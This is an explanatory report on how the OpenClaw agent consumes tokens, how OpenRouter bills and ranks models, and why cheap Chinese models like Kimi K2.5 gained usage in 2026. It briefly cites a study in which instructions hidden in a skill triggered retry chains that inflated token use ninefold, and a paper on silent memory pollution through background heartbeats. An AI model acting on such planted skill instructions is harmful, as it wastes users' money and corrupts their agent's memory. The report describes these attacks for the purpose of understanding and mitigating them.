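# OpenClaw's token use and the Chinese AI models that gained from it in 2026

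## OpenClaw, tokens and OpenRouter

In March 2026 Chinese media reported that OpenClaw, a free AI assistant program, had become the largest user of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They also reported that cheap Chinese models had gained the most from that traffic, including Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

### The program

OpenClaw is an agent, meaning software that lets a language model act through tools over many steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns text, it can also write code, edit files and browse the web for its user, as Drew explained in *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* when the program first attracted wide attention. Its author is Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who earlier founded the document-software company PSPDFKit.

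Steinberger first published the program in November 2025 as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay", or Warelay. By January it had become Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. After Anthropic's lawyers objected, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026 and OpenClaw on January 30, so reports from that winter use several names for the same program. In the OpenClaw blog post announcing the final name, he reported more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub and 2 million visitors in one week.

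In mid-February, Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, followed in the summer, on July 8 according to the job site Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation* page. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the foundation has full-time staff, its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. OpenAI is another major donor, and the Chinese internet company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers. The announcement also gives a figure of 4.5 million new "claws" a week, without explaining how the foundation counts them or how many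 stay in use.

OpenClaw is free, but running it costs money. A user installs it on a laptop, a home server or a rented server, and each running installation is called an instance. The user then controls it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat app. The download contains no language model. Some people run a model on their own hardware, but users usually open an account with an outside vendor and paste the account's key (a long password that ties each request to whoever pays for it) into OpenClaw's settings. According to OpenClaw's documentation, setting up Moonshot's models requires little more than that key and a line naming the default model. Switching to a cheaper vendor therefore takes a few minutes, and the user keeps the same chats, files and habits.

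Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a Chinese technology blogger, Yuan Guoxing, on the cost of running OpenClaw in the spring. A Mac Mini cost at least 4,300 yuan, when in stock, and an entry-level cloud server cost 50 to 200 yuan a month. Tokens from a cheap Chinese model added 30 to 80 yuan a month, which Yuan said was barely enough to keep the assistant running.

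### Tokens, context and model calls

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write and that vendors bill by. Three English words come to roughly four tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of China's National Data Administration introduced a Chinese word for token, *ciyuan*, at a press conference in March 2026 and described tokens as the unit of settlement between the supply of technology and commercial demand.

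Suppose someone writes to OpenClaw over WhatsApp, "When is the plumber's bill due? Put it in my calendar." The message is about fifteen tokens long, but OpenClaw sends the model a much longer text. This text contains standing instructions on how to behave, descriptions of every available tool, the conversation so far and, at the end, the new message. All the text sent to the model in one request is the context, and one request together with its reply is a model call.

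The model's first reply is an instruction to search the user's mail for "plumber", because the bill with the due date is not yet in the context. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. The second reply names an email to open, the third contains the calendar entry, and the fourth is the sentence the user reads in WhatsApp. One short message therefore takes four model calls. The model keeps no memory between calls, so OpenClaw has to send the earlier text again each time, and the total token count is much higher than the number of words the user typed.

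The harness is the part of the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and calls the model again. The harness and the model are separate products, often from different companies. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes keeping Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, with all its settings, and replacing only the model with one of Moonshot's, accessed through OpenRouter. OpenClaw's users do the same when they change that one line. The harness largely determines how many tokens a task takes, while the choice of model determines what each token costs and who gets paid.

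### How vendors charge

Most vendors charge per million tokens, with one rate for input (the context) and a higher one for output (the reply). Output costs more because a model can process a long input in parallel but has to produce its reply one token at a time. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, according to *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四，DeepSeek一个模* (张, 2026), a weekly Chinese column on OpenRouter's figures.

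Many vendors add a third rate, for cached input. A model works through its context from the beginning, and the work it does on any stretch depends only on that stretch and what comes before it. If two calls open with the same 45,000 tokens, the intermediate results for those tokens are the same both times. The vendor can store them after the first call and start the second at the point where the text begins to differ. This is prompt caching, and vendors charge less for the input it covers. It works only on an unchanged opening. A single altered word near the top, such as a clock time in the instructions, forces the model to process everything after it afresh. The bill for one call is then:

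cost = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

At the Opus 5.5 rates, a call with 50,000 tokens of context and a 500-token reply costs 21 cents without caching, with 20 cents for the input and 1 cent for the output. If 45,000 of the input tokens repeat the previous call and are billed at a tenth of the normal rate, or 40 cents per million (a figure chosen for illustration), the cached tokens cost 1.8 cents, the 5,000 new tokens 2 cents and the reply 1 cent. The total is then 4.8 cents, a drop of more than three quarters. The token volume, which counts input and output together, is 50,500 in both cases.

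Agents repeat themselves so much that the cached rate can matter more to their users than the list price. 张 calls V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the most economical choice for agents because its cached rate is so low, and suggests that this may have helped it to the top of OpenRouter's list in October. A November instalment of the column, DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, makes the same point about the model's next version, saying that its real cost falls below an already low list price because frequent calls reuse earlier work.

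Instead of metered billing, customers can choose a flat-rate plan, which allows model use up to some limit for a fixed monthly fee. In *3 个月用了 287 亿的 token。。。*, a post on the Chinese programmers' forum V2EX, khalilgao1337 (2026) reported holding two such plans at $200 a month each, one for Claude and one for OpenAI's GPT models. A counting program recorded 28.7 billion tokens in three months. The fees come to $1,200, or about 4 cents per million tokens. If all those tokens had been cached input at the 40 cents per million assumed above, a metered account would have cost about $11,500. This is one heavy user's home-made tally, and the post concerns subscriptions in general rather than OpenClaw. Still, it shows why a vendor with flat-rate customers has reason to fear software that runs around the clock. Heavier use brings in more money on a metered account, but a subscriber who uses ten times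 as many tokens pays the same fee and costs the vendor more to serve.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a company founded in early 2023, lets people use models from many vendors with one account, one key and one bill, where they would normally need a separate set for each vendor. A user sends OpenRouter a request that names a model, and OpenRouter forwards it to a provider that runs that model, then returns the reply. When Stripe, the American payments company, announced in August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter, it said the service offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith (2026), in *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, reported the price, and FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026) dates the announcement of the completed purchase to November 10.

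Customers buy credits in dollars in advance, and OpenRouter deducts the cost of each request at the provider's own rates, with no markup. It makes its money by adding a 5.5% fee, with a minimum of 80 cents, to each purchase of credits. Customers who already have a key from a vendor can use it to route requests through OpenRouter, paying no fee on the first $25,000 of use each month and 5% on the rest. Many models also have free versions with tight limits on use.

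OpenRouter's fee is based on dollars spent, so it depends on token volume only indirectly. A hundred dollars buys 25 million tokens at $4 per million, or 500 million at 20 cents, and OpenRouter collects $5.50 either way. When traffic shifts to cheaper models, token volume can therefore multiply while income grows much more slowly for everyone in the chain.

The available estimates don't clearly show how far that happened to OpenRouter itself. In *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, written for the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) put annualized revenue at $19 million at the end of 2025 and $50 million in March 2026. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund put it at $140 million in July and added that since March token volume had nearly tripled while income per token had dropped by about 60%. Together, those two changes would have raised revenue by only about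 a fifth, but the estimates have it rising 2.8-fold. The drop in income per token probably covers a longer period, or uses a different measure, than the other two figures. The estimates are better evidence that OpenRouter's revenue rose steeply than of any rate per token.

OpenRouter's token volume is better documented. Asplund gives 1 trillion tokens a day for February 2026. OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion a day in August, from over 10 million developers and companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives a total of 210 trillion for the week ending November 22, or 30 trillion a day.

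OpenRouter also publishes rankings, which are the source of most claims about OpenClaw and Chinese models. One ranks models by token volume. Another ranks apps, the programs that send the requests, and each large app has a page listing the models its users call most. In early December, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page ranked the program ninth among apps for the day, with 504 different models in use. According to a note on OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, the order reflects adoption, not model quality. The order is also a poor measure of spending, because a token from a free model counts as much as one from the most expensive model.

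Few other companies publish comparable data, so journalists and investors rely heavily on these tables. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) calls them a key source of industry data. Orrick was OpenRouter's law firm in the sale, but weekly press reports on the rankings support that description. The tables cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter, a small part of the world's traffic. Li, in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*, reports 22.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter for the last full week of March 2026, or a little over 3 trillion a day. The National Data Administration put China's own use at 140 trillion a day around that time.

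### The Chinese vendors and their open models

Five Chinese companies recur in those rankings:

- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Kimi K2.5 is the one in the March reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, had the most-used model on OpenRouter in February, M2.5. Its M3.1 Flash came out in the autumn.
- Z.ai, also known by its older name Zhipu, makes the GLM series, from GLM-5 in February to GLM 5.3 Flash later in the year.
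- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous abroad in early 2025, when its models upset American assumptions about how far behind China was. Its V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's list in October.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models. Step 5 Preview entered the list in October in fourth place.

A City News Service report lists the February models, and *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives the October ranking.

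All five companies have released open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and can run if they have the hardware. Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on November 4, under Moonshot's own licence. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs data-centre hardware to run, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any Mac Mini has.

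Most people who use an open-weight model therefore still pay a company to run it. That company does not have to be the developer, because once the weights are public, any hosting firm with enough hardware can offer the same model at its own price. OpenRouter lets customers sort a model's providers by price. When an outside host handles a request for a Kimi model, the tokens count towards Kimi in OpenRouter's ranking, but the customer's payment goes to the host. Whether Moonshot receives any of it depends on the licence and any terms the two companies have agreed.

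## Why one OpenClaw instance uses millions of tokens a day

Someone who sends OpenClaw fifty short messages a day types perhaps a thousand tokens. Their instance can still use several million, because nearly everything it sends to the model is text it has sent before.

### One request from start to finish

According to OpenClaw's *Agent Loop*, the program handles each message in a fixed sequence: it takes in the message, assembles the context, calls the model, runs any tool the model calls, passes the reply to the user and saves the session, which is one continuing conversation with its stored history. Within a session, OpenClaw finishes one run of this sequence before starting another.

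Take the plumber's bill again. Before the first model call, OpenClaw builds an opening text. According to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, it does this afresh on every run and includes:

- a list of the available tools, with short descriptions
- a list of installed skills, which are written instructions for particular jobs (the model sees only a short entry for each and opens the full text when it needs it)
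- the workspace files, which hold the user's standing instructions, the assistant's personality, facts about the user and long-term memory
- the time, the rules for replies and heartbeats, and details of the machine and model.

OpenClaw's *Token Use and Costs* documentation for February 2026 has nearly the same list, so the opening contained much the same things when the March reports appeared.

According to its documentation as of November, OpenClaw cuts off any single workspace file at 20,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000. The combined limit is 15,000 tokens at four characters per token, the documentation's rule of thumb for English. Many users stay well below that. GraphScope's *OpenClaw Users* (March 2026), an analysis of complaints about unexpected token use, gives 29,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 tokens, as an example of a bloated opening. Outside tools can add more.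 Quesma points out that the classic form of MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models, sends the entire tool catalogue on every turn, even if the model uses none of it.

OpenClaw places the conversation and the new message after the opening text, then makes the four calls described earlier. After each tool run, it adds the model's request and the tool's result to the history. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

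If the opening is 15,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, the four calls contain 15,000, 16,500, 18,000 and 19,500 tokens. A message of about 15 tokens therefore uses 69,000 tokens of input, assuming the user hasn't already talked to the assistant in that session. If the session already contains 50,000 tokens of conversation, each call includes those too, and the total rises to 269,000.

Other agents work the same way. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that Claude Code has the model read the instructions, the user's message and everything added to the conversation since. OpenClaw differs mainly in how long its sessions last and how often it calls the model unprompted.

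### How the total grows

The same arithmetic works for a session of any length. Call the fixed opening text P, the text that each call adds to the history g, and the number of calls n. The first call sends P tokens, the next sends P + g, and call number k sends P + (k − 1)g. Adding up all n calls gives:

total input = nP + g·n(n − 1)/2

The opening text appears in all n calls, which accounts for nP. The text added after the first call appears in the n − 1 later calls, the text added after the second in n − 2, and so on down to one. These counts add up to n(n − 1)/2.

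Suppose, for illustration, that the opening text is P = 15,000 tokens, each call adds g = 1,500 tokens, and the task takes n = 40 calls. The opening text then accounts for 600,000 tokens and the accumulated history for 1,170,000, a total of 1.77 million. The last call contains all the distinct text, which is only 73,500 tokens, so OpenClaw sends each token about 24 times on average.

| Calls in the session | Opening text, resent | History, resent | Total input | History's share |
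|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150,000 | 67,500 | 217,500 | 31% |
| 40 | 600,000 | 1,170,000 | 1,770,000 | 66% |
| 80 | 1,200,000 | 4,740,000 | 5,940,000 | 80% |
| 120 | 1,800,000 | 10,710,000 | 12,510,000 | 86% |

The tokens used by the opening text grow in proportion to the number of calls, while those used by the history grow roughly with the square of that number. At these values, the two are equal at 21 calls, after which the history uses more. Doubling a session from 40 calls to 80 more than triples the total.

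In the 120-call session, reducing what each step adds saves more tokens than trimming the instruction files, which is where users who want a smaller bill often start. Halving what each step adds saves 5.4 million tokens, or 43%, while halving the opening text saves 900,000, or 7%.

### Large results and shortened histories

Real sessions grow less evenly than the formula assumes. A calendar entry may add fifty tokens, while a web page may add thousands. Quesma puts a page of raw HTML, the code behind a web page, at tens of thousands of tokens, even when the agent needs only one fact from it.

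OpenClaw therefore limits the size of each tool result according to the model's context window, the largest context the model accepts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the cap is 16,000 characters for windows below 100,000 tokens, 32,000 for windows from 100,000 up to 200,000, and 64,000 for larger windows, including those of exactly 200,000. The highest cap allows about 16,000 tokens, slightly more than the opening text in the example. If a web page of that size arrives after the fifth of 40 calls, the 35 later calls all include it, which adds 560,000 tokens to the session.

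OpenClaw shortens what it sends to the model in two ways. Pruning trims old tool results just before a call. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Session Pruning* (January 2026), pruning leaves user and model messages, recent tool results and the history saved on disk unchanged. Compaction goes further and replaces older conversation with a summary that stays in the history.

Compaction is on by default, but it starts late. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, OpenClaw compacts the history and retries the request when the model's provider returns an error that the input is too long. The guide says OpenClaw also checks the context after each successful turn and compacts it if it is within a reserved margin of the model's context window limit.

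A larger window therefore allows a longer and more expensive history. In the example, the context nears 200,000 tokens after about 120 calls. With a window of a million tokens, which OpenClaw uses for several recent Claude models, the same session could run for about 650 calls and send about 326 million tokens before it hit the limit. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenClaw sets a default budget of 272,000 tokens even though the window is over a million, partly because OpenAI charges a higher rate for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 tokens.

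Compaction also uses tokens. Before it removes the history, OpenClaw runs an extra, silent turn in which the model can save important facts to files, according to codepointer's *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*. That turn still includes the full history, so it is among the largest in the session. Even so, compaction usually soon saves more tokens than it uses. Three separate sessions of 40 calls use 5.3 million tokens in total, while one session of 120 calls uses 12.5 million, and a few summaries use far less than the 7.2 million difference.

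Failed steps increase token use. When a tool returns an error, the model tries something else, and each new attempt is another call with the whole context. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that routine tasks can run up unbounded use when an agent keeps processing large files without a limit per task. It also cites an attack by Dong and colleagues (2026), who hid instructions in a skill that set off chains of retries and raised token use up to ninefold. The attack was deliberate, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary failures, but a badly written skill could set off similar retries by accident.

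### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

OpenClaw also calls the model when nobody has written to it. At a set interval, it sends a "heartbeat", which prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention, such as urgent mail or a meeting to prepare for. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's July documentation, *Heartbeat*. At 30 minutes, that is 48 calls a day. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw hides, so the user doesn't see that the call took place.

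*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a security paper from March, points out that the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's ordinary conversation. This also determines the heartbeat's cost, because OpenClaw has to send the whole conversation for the model to check whether anything is pending, and usually nothing is.

According to OpenClaw's documentation from April, a heartbeat with full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 48 heartbeats a day use about 4.8 million tokens, not counting the user's own requests. Early in a session, when the context is 20,000 tokens, they use just under a million.

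The real number can be higher or lower than that estimate. A heartbeat takes several calls instead of one if the model opens the mailbox. But OpenClaw skips the heartbeat if the user's checklist file is empty, no task on it is due, the session is busy, or the time is outside a window the user has set. If the checklist file is missing, the heartbeat still runs. Sessions can also expire after a day or after a period without messages. Heartbeats don't count as messages, so an abandoned conversation can drop out of the context even while heartbeats continue.

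OpenClaw gained two options in March that let heartbeats use far fewer tokens. A dated copy of its documentation shows that on March 5 the developers added an option to leave out most workspace files. On March 14, Zhang (2026) added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the conversation, and estimated in *Heartbeat*, the note accompanying the code change, that this would reduce each heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At that rate, a day of heartbeats uses at most 240,000 tokens. The estimate assumes short workspace files, and an instance with 15,000 tokens of them would need both options to reach it. Neither option was available in January or February, when OpenClaw first spread, and both were still off by default in July.

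Users can also make heartbeats more frequent, sometimes without keeping track. *TIL* (2026), a short note from February, describes a set-up in which the heartbeat was listed as hourly in the checklist but configured to run every five minutes. That is 288 heartbeats a day, or 28.8 million tokens if each uses 100,000.

Scheduled jobs add to the token use. A user might set up a job, with its own instructions, to summarize the news every morning at seven. Many such jobs run in their own session, which includes the opening text but not the day's conversation, so each run uses far fewer tokens than a heartbeat in a long session.

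In August, OpenClaw's developers grouped heartbeats and scheduled jobs under the name Automations. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an automation can wait for a condition and start a run only when something changes, which avoids many calls that end in "nothing to do". OpenClaw now also switches off a recurring job after ten failures in a row, whereas previously a broken job could keep running until its owner noticed.

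### What users have measured

The March reports described hundreds or thousands of full-context calls a day. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost put a heavy user's daily use at 50 million tokens, the equivalent of 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each.

Heartbeats at the default interval account for about 50 of those calls, and the other 450 have to come from tasks and scheduled jobs. At four calls per request, as with the plumber's bill, the user would have to send more than a hundred requests a day. If the requests are research or programming tasks of 40 calls each, eleven or twelve are enough. The average size of 100,000 tokens per call is harder to reach. With the values used above, a session has to run for about 114 calls before its average call is that large, so the day would consist of four or five long sessions. That fits someone who gives the agent substantial work all day rather than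 someone who uses it for reminders.

One published OpenClaw session log recorded 21.5 million tokens in a day, 79% of them cached input, though a single log isn't enough to establish an average.

Light use takes far fewer tokens. Yuan Guoxing's figure for tokens from a cheap Chinese model is 30 to 80 yuan a month, or roughly $4.50 to $12. At an assumed average price of 20 cents per million tokens, that buys 0.75 to 2 million tokens a day. Default heartbeats in a long session would use more than that, which fits Yuan's remark that the budget was barely enough.

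In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user reports paying more than $400 in one week for Claude, an expensive model. The post attributes the bill to the large context at the start of each session and to the sub-agents that OpenClaw kept starting in parallel. A sub-agent is a second agent that takes on part of a task. Each one has its own context, so three sub-agents also send three starting contexts.

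The largest published figures come from Steinberger, who in spring 2026 posted a screenshot of a 30-day OpenAI bill for $1,305,088.81, covering 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests. OpenAI, his employer, paid the bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, a team of three had run about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on OpenClaw's code.

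The average request on that bill was about 79,000 tokens, so the 100,000 in OpenClaw's documentation is believable for an agent in the middle of a long task. Each Codex instance made about 2,500 requests and used 200 million tokens a day, so an agent that never stops working can make thousands of large calls a day. But these agents ran in a different harness, on software development, and The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* attributes the size of the bill to continuous operation without budget limits. The bill is therefore weak evidence of how many tokens a typical OpenClaw installation on a home server uses.

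Steinberger's spending kept rising. At a conference in October, he said his tokens for the previous month had cost about $10 million (金融界, *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体*, 2026). When the audience was surprised, he added that some of the tokens had produced nothing of value.

Better data on ordinary instances are scarce, partly because tokens are hard to count. If a connection drops before the vendor sends its final usage report, OpenClaw has no token count for that reply and marks the total as incomplete. The running counter in its control panel shows only output tokens, which are often a tiny part of what an agent uses. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement study from October, tested a March version of OpenClaw on sets of mathematics and science questions, but its token records for OpenClaw are incomplete for several of these sets.

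### How much depends on the harness

To separate the program's share of token use from the model's, testers run the same model in different programs, called harnesses. The technology site The New Stack published such a comparison of OpenClaw, Claude Code and the coding assistant Aider on August 27, 2026. Token use differed 70-fold across the three, according to ClawBeat's *Aider, Claude Code, and OpenClaw ran an identical model* (2026). ClawBeat's summary doesn't give a total for each harness, so it doesn't show how OpenClaw compared with the other two.

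Two academic studies also found large differences between harnesses, although neither reports on OpenClaw. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates with the same model stayed within eight percentage points of each other. Each harness also failed in its own way. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out with both models in the study. An agent in such a loop keeps using tokens without getting closer to an answer.

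*What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly*, by Liu and Han of Shandong University, compares Claude Code, OpenCode and the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), the study used five open-weight models, along with 45 especially hard programming tasks and a pool of 447 others, all taken from real software projects. The researchers ran ten of the combinations twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

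Dickson (2026) reported in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that the cost per task differed by up to a factor of three between harnesses using the same model. On the larger set of tasks, the most elaborate and most minimal harnesses had equivalent success rates, within a margin of five points, and the third did worse. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, as did rerunning the same set-up.

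The factor of three is a difference in cost, so it can't be compared directly with the factors of 40 and 70, which are differences in tokens. When a harness resends a long, unchanged context, most of it is billed at the low cached rate, so two harnesses can differ much less in cost than in token count. The studies also used different tasks and programs, so they don't give a single multiplier for the effect of the harness. For OpenClaw, they support only the more limited conclusion that much of an agent's token use can come from the design of the software, with little or no gain in results.

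Like OpenClaw, other agents send a long opening text before the user's request. Systima's *Claude Code Sends 4.7x More Tokens Than OpenCode Before Reading Your Prompt* (2026) measured this text in two coding harnesses. Quesma gives figures of 32,800 and 6,900 tokens for such openings, which is almost the same ratio. OpenClaw allows up to 15,000 tokens for its workspace files, which falls between those two figures.

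Token use also depends on the model, because some models take more steps and write more at each step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same tasks. Higher token use didn't bring higher accuracy, which often peaked at an intermediate cost. Kimi-K2 is older than K2.5, the model in the March reports, so the gap may have changed. If a user switches to a model that uses more tokens per task, token volume rises even though the amount of work stays the same.

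The models in that study also systematically underestimated their own token use, and their estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with the real totals (0.39 at best). An OpenClaw user who asks the assistant what a job will cost will probably get an answer that is too low.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching can remove most of the cost of this repetition. In the 40-call session, 73,500 input tokens are new and the other 1,696,500 are repeats. If the vendor caches every repeat and bills it at a tenth of the normal rate, the input costs as much as 243,150 tokens at full price, a saving of 86%. The session still counts as 1.77 million tokens of input.

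Actual savings are usually smaller. On the logged day, 79% of the 21.5 million tokens were cache reads. At the same discount, and with all other tokens billed at the normal input rate, caching would have cut the bill by about 71%.

Part of the shortfall arises because vendors keep cached work for only a limited time. Anthropic offers five minutes or one hour, and charges more than the normal input rate to store text. If the cache lasts five minutes and the heartbeat comes every 30, an otherwise idle instance's cache expires before each heartbeat, and the vendor processes all 100,000 tokens again. With a one-hour cache, each heartbeat reuses the earlier work and keeps it available for the next call. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a 55-minute interval to keep the one-hour cache from expiring, but also advises users to compare their total usage, since every extra turn uses tokens.

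Changes to the text, such as an added tool or edited instructions, cause the rest of the cache misses. Pruning also causes misses, because it edits old results in the middle of the history. OpenClaw has an optional mode that prunes only after the cache has expired, so that pruning doesn't lose the discount on cached tokens.

Because of this, a user can use fewer tokens but pay more. Quesma cites a measurement in which compressing the cached part of the context reduced the token count by 38% but raised the cost by 6.8%.

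## January 2026: Kimi K2.5 becomes a cheap model for OpenClaw

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, the day Steinberger renamed his program Moltbot. Two weeks later, OpenClaw users were reporting on X that K2.5 had become the model the program called most often. At list prices, it cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus, and several companies temporarily offered it for free.

### Why each token is cheap to serve

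Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. A typical layer contains 384 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects eight of them for each token. DeepInfra, a hosting company that reproduces the model's specification sheet, lists 61 layers, 60 of which use this design, and one additional expert that processes every token.

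Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, or about 64 billion operations for K2.5. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 2.1 trillion, or 32 times as many.

The design doesn't save memory, because the vendor has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token needs it. It therefore suits a busy service better than a home computer. The model uses eight of its 384 experts for each token, so each expert handles one token in 48 on average. If a server is working on 480 tokens at once from many customers, each expert gets about ten, and the server can fetch that expert's parameters from memory once for all ten. A computer running the model for one person can't spread each fetch across many customers' tokens.

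K2.5 also compresses the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens, a method called multi-head latent attention. The vendor then needs less memory during a call and for the cache between calls, which matters for agents because their contexts are long.

Moonshot published the weights, so other companies could sell the same model. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the download was 595 gigabytes and suggested that a pair of $10,000 Mac Studios might run it at home. He also quoted the licence, under which commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2.5". This condition involves no fee, so a host could keep everything its customers paid for K2.5.

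One such host, SiliconFlow, charged almost the same as Moonshot. Its *關於Kimi-K2.5* lists $0.55 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, compared with Moonshot's $0.60 and $3.00. SiliconFlow didn't have to recover the cost of developing the model, so its price is some evidence that Moonshot wasn't selling far below the cost of serving it. But either company could have been accepting losses to win customers.

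### What an agent needs from its model

OpenClaw can run a tool only if the model's request is correctly formatted, with the tool's exact name and valid arguments. A chatbot user can overlook a small mistake in a long answer, but one bad request can make an agent's remaining steps fail. If a task takes 40 calls and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 67% of such tasks without an error. At 95%, it completes 13%.

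Recovery from errors changes those numbers a lot. If the model is right 95% of the time but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one call in 200 leaves a mistake unrepaired. The model would then finish 82% of the 40-call tasks.

The harness can help with both problems. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) for early February includes a fix that repairs malformed tool calls. According to Clawspiral's *OpenClaw 2026.4.1-beta.1 Pre-Release* (2026), the developers also strengthened the default instructions in April on recovering from weak results and checking work before giving a final answer.

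Moonshot trained K2.5 for this kind of work in two stages. It first trained the model on example solutions from earlier Kimi models and in-house specialist models, with an emphasis on precise tool calls. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. For tasks with a checkable result, Moonshot based the reward on fixed rules.

The third requirement is a long context, for the reasons given in the previous section. Moonshot lengthened its training texts in stages, from 4,096 tokens to 262,144, which was also the most K2.5 accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 normally accepted 200,000. In the earlier example, a session could run for about 165 calls on K2.5 before it filled the context window, and about 124 on Opus.

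### Training for several agents at once

Moonshot also trained K2.5 to split a large job among sub-agents working in parallel, a feature it calls Agent Swarm. According to Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

During this training, only the coordinating agent learns. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions, so the coordinator can treat their answers as it would treat any other tool result. Its reward has three parts:

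reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents started) + λ₂ × (sub-tasks finished) + quality of the result

The first part discourages the coordinator from doing everything itself. The second stops it from collecting rewards for sub-agents that achieve nothing. Moonshot gradually reduced both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

Moonshot limited the length of these tasks by counting "critical steps". For each stage, this count adds the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the coordinator takes one step and starts ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each, the count is 21, although the model has taken 201 steps. The limit therefore rewards speed without penalizing the extra tokens, which the customer pays for.

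In Moonshot's test of wide web searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the accuracy score from 72.8% to 79.0%. At launch, Moonshot offered the swarm as a trial on its own website. OpenClaw starts sub-agents through its own tools, so its users got a model trained to delegate but may not have seen the same gains in speed and accuracy.

### Moonshot's own test results

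Moonshot compared K2.5 with the leading American models of January. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models try to fix real software bugs, K2.5 scored 76.8%, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It trailed Opus by more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, scoring 50.8% to Opus's 59.3%. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6%, above Opus at 37.0% but below GPT-5.2 at 65.8%.

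Moonshot chose the test set-up for its own model. It urged the model to use tools deeply and proactively in the search tests, and it ran the software tests in a framework it had built. In February, Willison described a coding comparison in which every model received the same instructions. Opus 4.5 came first and K2.5 was in the top ten, which broadly agrees with Moonshot's coding results.

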